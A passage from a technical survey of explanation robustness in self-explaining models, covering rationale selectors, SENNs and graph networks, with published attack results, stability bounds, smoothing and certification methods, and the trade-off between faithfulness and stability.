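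A threshold rule keeps or drops each word based only on that word's score. With a threshold of 0.5, the selector would have kept "brilliant", "superb" and "slow" both times, but it would have dropped a word whose score fell from 0.501 to 0.499. Under a top-k rule, a word can also drop out when its own score hasn't changed, because another word's score has risen above it.

Training does little to create large gaps. If a review contains ten clearly positive words and any two are enough to predict the label, there are 45 possible pairs, and neither the classification loss nor the limit on length favours any of them.

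### Replacing one word with a synonym

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, measured how often ordinary edits change a rationale. (This is not the Zheng who attacked SENNs.) They trained two models to rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. The policy gradient (PG) model outputs a mask of ones and zeros. The continuous relaxation (CR) model gives each word a value from 0 to 1 and scales the word's internal representation by it. The researchers counted a word as selected if its value was above zero, and each model selected about a quarter of the words.

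Each edit replaced one noun, verb or adjective, such as "piece" with "slice". The language model BERT generated 30 words that would fit the sentence, and the edit used the highest-ranked one that the lexical database WordNet lists as a synonym. People checked 100 edits and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment and that in all 91 the same rationale still supported the prediction. The table covers only edits that left the model's predicted label unchanged.

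| | CR model | PG model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unedited sentences | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Edits that left the rationale unchanged | 66.5% | 77.4% |
| Edits that changed the selection of one word | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Edits that changed the selection of two or more words | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Share of selection changes that fell on the replaced word | 29.6% | 78.3% |

In the last row, a selection change is one word entering or leaving the rationale. In the CR model, over 70% of these changes fell on words that the edit had not touched. The figures in the table work out to about 43 selection changes per 100 edits in the CR model, roughly 30 of them at untouched words, and about 24 in the PG model, only five of them at untouched words.

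The changes at untouched words are harder to defend than those at replaced words, since a new word may reasonably receive a new score. In the CR model, these changes often occurred five or more words from the edit, and typically about twice as far away as in the PG model. Neither model uses a top-k rule, so selecting one word does not force out another. The selector must have scored the distant words differently because their context had changed. Zheng, Booth and colleagues also found that the changes were spread over most sentences rather than concentrated in a few fragile ones.

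The CR figures may overstate the changes that matter to the prediction, because a word whose value rises from 0 to 0.01 counts as newly selected although it barely affects the predictor. Most edits also left both models' rationales unchanged. But the edits were ordinary synonym swaps, with no search for harmful ones, so the rates are a better guide to everyday use than to how often an attack would succeed.

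People also had trouble anticipating the changes. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge studied ten of a model's decisions, then tried to match rationales to the original and edited versions of other sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, little better than guessing.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues argue that the selected words may not explain the prediction. They describe a selector that predicts the label from the whole text, then selects the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor can recover the label by counting the selected words. This model can be as accurate as the classifier hidden in the selector, but its rationale doesn't explain the prediction. The rationale would also be perfectly stable in the test above, because the selected positions depend only on the predicted label. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and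 How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in self-explaining graph networks, whose explanations can be unrelated to how they infer the label.

### Inserting text that takes over the rationale

Selecting words can protect the prediction, because text that the selector leaves out cannot mislead the predictor. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding misleading sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" to positive beer reviews. The accuracy of SPECTRA, a rationale model, fell by 5.7 points, compared with 34.3 for a network that reads the whole review. Rationale models generally held up better than the ordinary network on four of the five tasks, but did worse on hotel reviews. One rationale model selected the adjective in "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" 98.5% of the time, probably because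 the task was to judge cleanliness.

On all five tasks, the rationales overlapped less with the words or sentences that served as the correct rationale when the misleading sentence was present, even where label accuracy held up.

*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents UAT2E, a method that attacks the rationale directly. It inserts the same trigger of 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), split into five groups, into every text in a dataset. One version of the attack steers the selector away from the words it chose before, and the other tries to make it select only the trigger. Both penalise any change in the prediction.

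The search for a trigger uses gradients to pick 15 candidate replacements for each token and keeps the one that most improves the objective, repeating this for up to 100 rounds. It requires access to the network's weights, although triggers found on one model also worked somewhat less well on others.

The experiments covered five rationale models (RNP, VIB, SPECTRA, FR and DR) and five datasets: film, beer and hotel reviews, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and MultiRC, which tests reading comprehension. With two text encoders, two ways of training and two versions of the attack, this made 200 tests. Zhang, Kong and colleagues found all the models vulnerable. They give the clearest figures for SPECTRA on beer reviews, where they also tried the hand-written sentences from the earlier study:

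| Inserted text | Accuracy | Overlap with human rationale | Inserted tokens selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT2E trigger | 91.67% → 91.13% | 38.56 → 26.94 | 51% |
| Hand-written sentence | 91.07% → 76.92% | 38.30 → 37.04 | 15% |

The trigger damaged the rationale but barely affected accuracy, while the hand-written sentence did the opposite. As with SENNs and concept bottleneck models, the damage depends on what the attack targets.

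Most of the good evidence stayed in the rationale even though the overlap fell. By the paper's formula, about 58% of the tokens that SPECTRA had selected stayed selected, compared with 83% of those that people had also marked. Much of the fall came from meaningless tokens joining the rationale. The trigger is also large enough for a reader to notice, since it adds 25 tokens of near-gibberish to reviews that average 143. Even so, the model's rationale included nonsense that gives no reason to call a beer attractive.

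VIB selected a much steadier share of the text than the other models did. Zhang, Kong and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because VIB uses a top-k rule, which fixes how many words the model selects but not which ones.

Adversarial training did not significantly help RNP. Its rationales remained vulnerable after it was trained on altered film reviews and MultiRC texts designed to make its labels more robust. One version, which used a GRU (an older kind of text encoder) on film reviews, was affected more than before the training. Adversarial training had helped Hoffmann and colleagues' prototype networks much more, but those networks were trained and tested with the same kind of pixel noise. RNP's training texts were altered with an earlier method that replaces words, while the attack inserts new ones, so the training may not have matched the test. Neither using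 BERT as the encoder nor training on rationales marked by people prevented the damage.

Training the selector itself looks more promising. Chen, He and colleagues inserted random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalised the selector for choosing them. This reduced the share of FEVER examples in which VIB selected a misleading sentence from 56% to about 9%. They did not test this training against a trigger found by search.

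### Explaining the same graph twice

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. A graph neural network describes each node with a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using messages from the node's neighbours. A self-explaining graph network uses the descriptions of the two nodes an edge joins to give that edge a score between 0 and 1. It multiplies the edges by their scores, runs this masked graph through the network again and usually predicts the label from the result. The explanation is the set of high-scoring edges, so if a cut-off is used to display it, small changes in the scores can make edges appear or disappear.

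In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the same network on the masked graph to get a second explanation. It should match the first if the first contained what mattered, but often it did not, which they call self-inconsistency. According to Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, the L1 distance between the two explanations (the sum of the absolute differences in their scores) was 16.87% for one network, SMGNN, on a set of artificial graphs. Their cosine similarity was 99.68%, so that measure alone would have made the two explanations look almost identical.

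Unlike adding noise, this test needs no perturbation budget or search, because the network's own explanation determines the change to the input. The change can be large, since the mask may suppress most of the graph, but it falls mainly on edges that the network scored as unimportant. The test therefore checks whether the explanation is sufficient, which is closer to faithfulness than to stability under small changes. It also examines only one altered graph per input, so a network could pass and still give a different explanation if someone added a single edge. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) and *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) present attacks that change edges in this way, but against post-hoc explanations.

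Tai, Zhong and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation, one that preserves the prediction when used alone, must also be self-consistent. This does not follow, because different masks can lead to the same prediction, just as different relevance scores can in a SENN. However, if the second mask is identical to the first and the network predicts only from the masked graph, the prediction must be the same, so self-consistency implies faithfulness under these conditions.

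### Why the second explanation differs

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to the messages between nodes. Suppose a node adds up messages of 2, 2 and −3 from its neighbours, for a total of 1. If the first explanation gives those edges scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the second pass multiplies the messages by these scores, and the total becomes 1.8 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 3.3. The node now has a different description, so every edge attached to it may receive a different score, even though the network's weights are the same.

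This doesn't explain why the edges that determine the label mostly kept their scores, while some unimportant edges did not. Tai, Liu and colleagues propose that the network learns a firm signal to score some edges high and others low, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. A limit on the total size of the explanation affects how many edges fall into each group. If the limit is loose, training does little to settle the scores of unimportant edges. If it is too tight, even important edges lose their signal.

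Their experiments on SMGNN fit this account. Under a weak limit, an unimportant edge's score changed along with the surrounding edges, while important edges stayed largely stable. Under the strongest limit, important edges became at least as sensitive to their surroundings, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. But Tai, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove causation, because they infer the groups from the behaviour the groups are supposed to explain.

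A loose limit can also make explanations differ between separately trained networks. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that networks trained with different random seeds gave inconsistent explanations, and attributed this to redundant edges that loose limits had failed to exclude.

### Using the difference to improve the explanation

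The fix that Tai, Liu and colleagues propose, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of every edge that changed between the two passes:

new score = max(0, (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the edge's first and second scores, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an unimportant edge scores 0.80 and then 0.30, while an important one scores 0.70 and then 0.68. With η = 1, their new scores are 0.40 and 0.69, so the important edge now ranks higher. The correction does not require retraining the explainer and adds 4–6% to the computing time.

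Another option is to train for consistency. After normal training, Tai, Zhong and colleagues freeze the part of the network that encodes the graph and fine-tune the rest with a penalty on the difference between the two explanations. In the SMGNN example, this reduced the distance from 16.87% to 1.84%, according to Papernotes.

The table compares the two methods on Benzene, a set of molecules with known correct explanations. The figures are AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen important edge scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one.

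| Network | Original | Self-Denoising | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| CAL | 77.6% | 79.1% | 88.7% |
| SMGNN | 84.4% | 88.1% | 90.1% |
| GSAT | 90.7% | 92.2% | 92.8% |

Self-Denoising raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets in the main experiment. Many gains were small because the original scores were already above 95%. The method makes the displayed explanation more accurate without changing the network, so the network is no more stable against an attacker who can change the graph.

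In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) also feed explanations back into the network, but multiply the successive masks together, so an edge's score can only fall. They tested this on graphs in which an irrelevant part often accompanies the shape that determines the label. Where this false correlation was strongest, the AUC of one version of GSAT rose from 72.0% to 80.5%, while its accuracy stayed at about 44%. Repeating the process too many times can make the results worse.

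*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) provides a bounded guarantee against edge changes. It divides each graph into subgraphs and combines their results by voting, so a limited number of edge changes can affect only a limited number of votes.

Consistency training can also make explanations consistent without making them useful. On Mutagenicity, another set of molecules, it raised GAT's average edge score to 99.99% of the maximum. The explanation marked nearly the whole molecule as important, so feeding it back into the model changed almost nothing, and keeping only the explanation never changed the prediction. But the explanation's AUC fell from 91.7% to 81.8%. Adding a limit on the explanation's size lowered the average edge score to 9.6% and raised the AUC to 98.3%.

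## What a stability guarantee for the whole explanation requires and costs

Property P3 limits only the relevance scores, so guaranteeing the stability of a SENN's whole explanation also requires limiting how much the concepts can change when the input changes.

### A bound on the contributions

Let eᵢ = θᵢhᵢ be the contribution of concept i to one class, and let a prime mark the values at the perturbed input. The change in a contribution splits into two parts:

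e′ᵢ − eᵢ = θ′ᵢ(h′ᵢ − hᵢ) + hᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)

The first part comes from the change in the concept and the second from the change in its score. Over all the concepts together, this gives

‖Δe‖ ≤ max|θ′| · ‖Δh‖ + max|h| · ‖Δθ‖

P3 states that ‖Δθ‖ ≤ L‖Δh‖. If the encoder also satisfies ‖Δh‖ ≤ K‖Δx‖ for some constant K, then

‖Δe‖ ≤ (max|θ′| + L · max|h|) · K · ‖Δx‖

The definition of a SENN supplies L, although the gradient penalty encourages a small L without enforcing one. The definition does not constrain K. The table shows the effect for max|θ′| = 2, max|h| = 1 and a perturbation of length 0.1.

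| | Concepts move by at most | Scores move by at most | Contributions move by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.5, K = 40 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| L = 0, K = 40 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| L = 0.5, K = 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The contributions in the running example were (1.8, −0.2, 0.05), so a bound of 10 permits almost any explanation. A bound of 0.25 keeps the first concept dominant, though the second could still rise from −0.2 to 0.05 and become positive. Holding the scores fixed, as in the second row, reduces the original bound by only a fifth.

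When h(x) = x, as in the COMPAS experiments, K is exactly 1 and P3 is enough. The gap matters for learned concepts.

Unlike the local Lipschitz estimate, this bound does not depend on the scale of the concepts. Dividing every concept value by 40 would reduce K from 40 to 1, but the scores would have to grow 40-fold to keep the predictions the same, and L would grow 1,600-fold. The bound would then be (80 + 800/40) × 1 × 0.1, which is still 10. A low K can therefore be interpreted only together with the size of the scores.

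For images, even K = 1 gives a weak guarantee. The bound uses straight-line distance, and changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3, the budget in the attack by Zheng and colleagues, moves the image by 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. With K = 1, the contributions could then change by 21. Getting back to 0.25 would take a K of about 0.012, which would also limit how much the concepts can differ between images. The concept vectors of an all-black and an all-white image could differ by at most 0.33, and the decoder would have to magnify differences at least 84-fold to rebuild both images exactly.

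These are worst-case figures, and a real encoder may be much steadier than its bound. A guarantee cannot assume so, however.

### Limiting what the encoder can do

The most direct method is to bound each layer. If each layer stretches distances by at most some factor, the whole encoder stretches them by at most the product of those factors, since a ReLU never increases a distance. For four layers, a factor of 2.5 each bounds K at about 39, and a factor of 1 each bounds it at 1. The bound holds for every input and perturbation, but it is usually higher than the true K because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

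*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to gradient maps. The gradient maps of two inputs differ by at most the network's largest curvature times the length of the path between the inputs. The paper bounds the curvature by the sizes of the layers' weights and the sharpness of the activation functions. This suggests three ways to limit curvature: keeping the weights small with weight decay, penalizing curvature directly, and replacing ReLU with Softplus, a rounded version of it. The second derivative of Softplus never exceeds β/4, where β is an adjustable parameter, so lowering β makes the network smoother.

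They tested the three measures on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise too weak to change the network's output much. Explanations before and after the noise were significantly more similar in the constrained networks, especially those that combined all three measures. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy, but this figure doesn't isolate the constraints' effect on accuracy. The theory also covers deliberate perturbations, but this experiment tested random ones.

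A SENN's encoder needs only a bound on its slope, not on its curvature, because its concepts are outputs of a network rather than gradients. The penalty that Dombrowski and colleagues use could be adapted with a small change. Computing every second derivative would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate the total from a random combination of them. The same method would estimate the total size of the encoder's slopes, which is at least as large as the local value of K. But a penalty acts only at the training images, so it would make a low K more likely without guaranteeing it.

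Stabilizing the scores is easier than stabilizing the encoder and seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) describes a SENN whose scores are the same for every input and take only three values: positive, negative or zero. Each class uses an average of five of the 50 learned features. Q-SENN reached 85.9% accuracy on the bird photographs, against 86.7% for an ordinary network, and 74.3% against 76.1% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues write that this exceeds the stability required of a SENN's weights, which is true because constant scores make L zero. However, Q-SENN does not constrain K any more than before. It also did far better than the ordinary network when bird photographs had misleading backgrounds (67.3% against 39.4%), but swapping a background is a much larger change than a perturbation,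 and accuracy does not show whether the features stayed the same.

#### Training against perturbations

Adversarial training of the encoder gives no guarantee, because a better search may find perturbations that training missed. It can still make attacks much less successful, with some loss of accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues found for concept bottleneck models.

Training a saliency map to resist attack normally requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) presents a scheme, ATEX, that avoids this by using only predictions and first derivatives. A SENN's concepts don't have this problem, because the search for an attack on them needs only first derivatives.

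How much training stabilizes an explanation depends on what the training targets. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) measures how many of the eight most important features stay in the top eight after an attack on the explanation. For gradient explanations on Adult, a dataset of census records, an ordinary network kept 87.6% of them and an adversarially trained one only 68.4%. A network trained with a version of R2ET, the paper's method for making explanations stable, kept 97.5%. With Integrated Gradients explanations, however, the same R2ET network kept 57.3% and the ordinary network 71.8%, so the stability trained into one kind of explanation did not carry over to the other. A SENN trained for steady scores could likewise end up with concepts no steadier than before.

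#### Contrastive concept learning

*C-SENN* replaces the decoder with two training terms that compare concept vectors. One pulls together the vectors of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. The other compares each image with a copy in which white noise replaces everything except the cars, signs and people found by an object detector. Across the dataset, each concept's values on the originals should correlate perfectly with its values on the copies, and different concepts should be uncorrelated.

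The test used photographs from a driver's view, with four possible actions such as stopping or turning left. It scored each model by average F1, which combines missed and false detections. *C-SENN* scored 0.618, compared with 0.539 for an earlier SENN adapted to such images, 0.610 for a concept bottleneck model and 0.367 for an ordinary network. So the contrastive terms improved accuracy. The original SENN could not run on these images.

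None of this bounds K. A correlation over thousands of images can be close to 1 even if a concept changes abruptly on a few of them, and the masked copies differ from the originals in their backgrounds rather than by small changes to every pixel. The network also computes its gradient penalty with respect to the object detector's internal features instead of the pixels. If those features change sharply with the pixels, a small mismatch in the penalty becomes a large one when measured at the pixels. Contrastive training may well produce steadier concepts, as agreement between two views seems to have done for PIP-Net's prototypes, but the experiments cover only accuracy and the regions each concept responds to, so they don't test this.

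#### Averaging over noise

Smoothing gives a stability guarantee for any encoder. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the results. Two nearby inputs share most of their noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analyse the stability of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and of a version of LIME that gives the same explanation as the number of samples grows. They state that the averaged explanation has a Lipschitz constant of G/(2σ), where G is the largest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. That constant looks slightly too small. For f(x) = G|x|, with its corner slightly rounded, the averaged slope changes at a rate of about 0.8G/σ near zero. A constant of 0.8G/σ holds in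 general, regardless of the number of features.

The same argument applies to concepts. A vector of three concept values between 0 and 1 is at most 0.87 from the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the averaged encoder has K ≤ 0.8 × 0.87/σ. Noise with σ = 0.25 limits K to about 2.8 for any original encoder. Lowering this limit to 1 would require a σ of about 0.7, which is 70% of the range from black to white, and few encoders could recognise much in an image that noisy.

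The guarantee applies to the exact average, which a computer can only estimate. For SmoothGrad, halving the error takes four times as many samples, although Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues needed far fewer samples in practice than their theory predicts.

A SENN must also predict from the averaged concepts and scores, because an explanation that showed the averages beside the original prediction would no longer add up to it. Suppose one noisy copy gives a score of 2 and a concept value of 1, and another gives 0 for both. The average contribution is 1, but the average score times the average concept value is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Predicting from the averages makes the SENN a different network, so its accuracy has to be measured again.

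### What the existing certificates cover

Several papers certify that explanations are stable, but often in the other sense of the word, meaning that the prediction stays the same when more features are added to the explanation. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) certifies this for a classifier that sees only the features an explanation marks as important.

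Their method, MuS, keeps each feature with probability λ, drops the rest at random, and averages the classifier's output over many such draws. Adding one feature to the explanation then changes any class probability by at most λ, because the classifier sees the new feature only that often. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the prediction is safe for up to

r = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

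added features. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = 1/4, r is 1.6, which covers one feature. With λ = 1/8 it covers three. Since the gap between probabilities cannot exceed 1, any guarantee at all requires λ ≤ 1/2, so the classifier must work with at least half its input missing.

Xue and colleagues tested MuS on ImageNet photographs divided into 64 patches and on the sentiment of tweets. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, and it fell more steeply for ResNet50, a convolutional network, than for the two transformers. They also searched for harmful additions, and the results suggested that many explanations were stable up to about half the input, far beyond the certified radius.

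*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* relaxes the requirement. It estimates the share of possible additions that leave the prediction unchanged by trying a random sample of them. About 150 tries give that share to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence. This works for any classifier and needs no smoothing, so the classifier loses no accuracy. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the share and largely preserved accuracy. However, the guarantee is only statistical. If 22 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 90% confident that at most a tenth of all additions would change it, but an attacker could still search for one that does.

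Neither certificate limits an explanation attack, because both hold the input fixed, start from its explanation, and cover only what happens to the label when that explanation grows. If a small edit makes a rationale model select different words, the certificate for the old selection doesn't apply to the new one. The certificates in *Interpretable but Fragile?* also protect only the label, not the concepts. The averaging result for SmoothGrad comes closer, since it limits how far the explanation moves when the input changes. Extending it to a SENN's concepts and scores looks straightforward in theory, but none of the work discussed here has done so and measured the loss of accuracy.

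### Whether an explanation ought to be stable

All these methods have drawbacks, so it matters whether stability is worth having. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call for it mainly when the goal is to understand the phenomenon behind the data, not to debug the network. They suggest that this goal may even require the explanation to be more stable than the network itself.

A post-hoc method can keep its explanation stable by leaving out whatever the network uses erratically. A SENN can't do this with its contributions, because they add up to the output. If the total for a class changes by some amount, the contributions of its k concepts must change by at least that amount divided by √k.

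The main objection to demanding stability is that a faithful explanation of an unstable model must also be unstable. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) argues that robustness generally conflicts with correctness. Suppose a decision tree for approving loans checks applicants' debts if they earn below 30,000, and how long they have held a job if they earn more. Applicants earning 29,999 and 30,001 may both get the loan, but for entirely different reasons. A method that gave them the same explanation would be wrong about at least one of them.

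When a LIME or SHAP explanation is unstable, a better method might often find a steadier explanation of the same network. Changing the method cannot help with a SENN, because its explanation is the computation itself and not an approximation of it. By this argument, the explanations under attack were accurate, and the attacks exposed a network that reaches the same label in very different ways for nearly identical inputs.

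This is correct if the scores are read only as a record of a multiplication, but readers also take them as coefficients. In the earlier sine wave example, the scores at (1.05, 0.95) were (1.45, 0.55), while the true slopes of the output at that point are about 1.04 and 0.96. Although the unstable scores accurately record the multiplication, they would lead a reader to conclude that the first feature matters far more than the second, when the two have almost the same effect.

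The function did not require unstable scores either, since a network could compute almost the same outputs in that example with scores that stay near (1, 1). The objection justifies only the instability that the function makes necessary, as in the loan example. Where the scores vary among values that all give the same total, stabilizing them would lose nothing that a reader needs.

Instability in the concepts is harder to excuse in this way, but also harder to condemn. If an altered image of a 9 produces the concept values of a 2, that response by the encoder is a fact about the network that a programmer should see, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is in the picture.

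### Measuring the trade-off

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model it explains. A robust model's explanations are stable without smoothing. For other models, smoothing makes explanations strictly more stable but may also make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, and their experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network are consistent with it.

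*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) also finds that stronger smoothing made the maps more stable but less like the network's actual gradient. Stability there means that two networks from different training runs give similar maps, so the result supports the trade-off but doesn't measure how the maps respond to perturbed inputs. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also describes gradient explanations becoming less faithful when smoothing removes noise from them.

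The source of the conflict is easy to see in a small case. Suppose that a function has a slope of 3 at one input and 1 at a similar one, and we choose explanations w₁ and w₂ to minimise

(w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 1)² + c(w₁ − w₂)²

The first two terms reward faithfulness and the third rewards stability. With c = 0 the explanations are 3 and 1. With c = 0.5 they are 2.5 and 1.5, and as c grows both approach 2, which is wrong at both inputs. If the slopes had been equal, faithfulness and stability would not have conflicted. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, optimise explanations this way for whole datasets, so a user can set the balance directly. They point out that increasing the smoothing in SmoothGrad does not reliably exchange one property for the other.

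*On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) describes smoothing methods as explaining a surrogate, a simplified stand-in for the network. A SENN differs because it can predict from its smoothed concepts and scores. The surrogate then becomes the model, and the explanation is again an exact record of what produced the prediction. Smoothing therefore reduces accuracy, which can be measured on a test set, rather than faithfulness in this sense.

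Some researchers doubt that the trade-off always holds. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that an explanation's worst error within a small neighbourhood has a lower limit, which rises with the gap between the explanation's sensitivity and the model's. An explanation that changes much more than the model's output must therefore be unfaithful somewhere nearby, and moderate smoothing can make it both more faithful and less sensitive. This fits the sine wave example, where the scores changed far more than the output.

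*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly reduced the faithfulness of some explanations by the usual measures but greatly increased what it calls robust faithfulness. It suggests that the unsmoothed explanations had fitted quirks that disappear under noise. The robust measures are the paper's own, though, and a measure that includes noise will naturally favour explanations averaged over noise. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones, because without robustness several conflicting accounts of the same behaviour can coexist. It acknowledges that the result may depend heavily on how one measures faithfulness.

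Readers also generalise from the few explanations they see, as Zhou and colleagues stress. In one sentiment classifier, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, so a reader might expect more positive words to score at least that much, but only 3.1% of them did. To be right 90% of the time, the reader would have had to predict a score anywhere between −0.01 and 1, a range too wide to be useful. Each score may have been correct, but the reader could learn almost nothing from them about the next sentence.

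Experiments with users suggest that the right balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nofshin and others in which people did better with faithful explanations when they audited a model for breaches of a rule, and better with robust ones when they answered "what if" questions about new cases. A post-hoc method can give auditors one explanation and other users a smoother one. A SENN has only one set of concepts and scores to show both groups, so how tightly the network is constrained determines which group it serves better.
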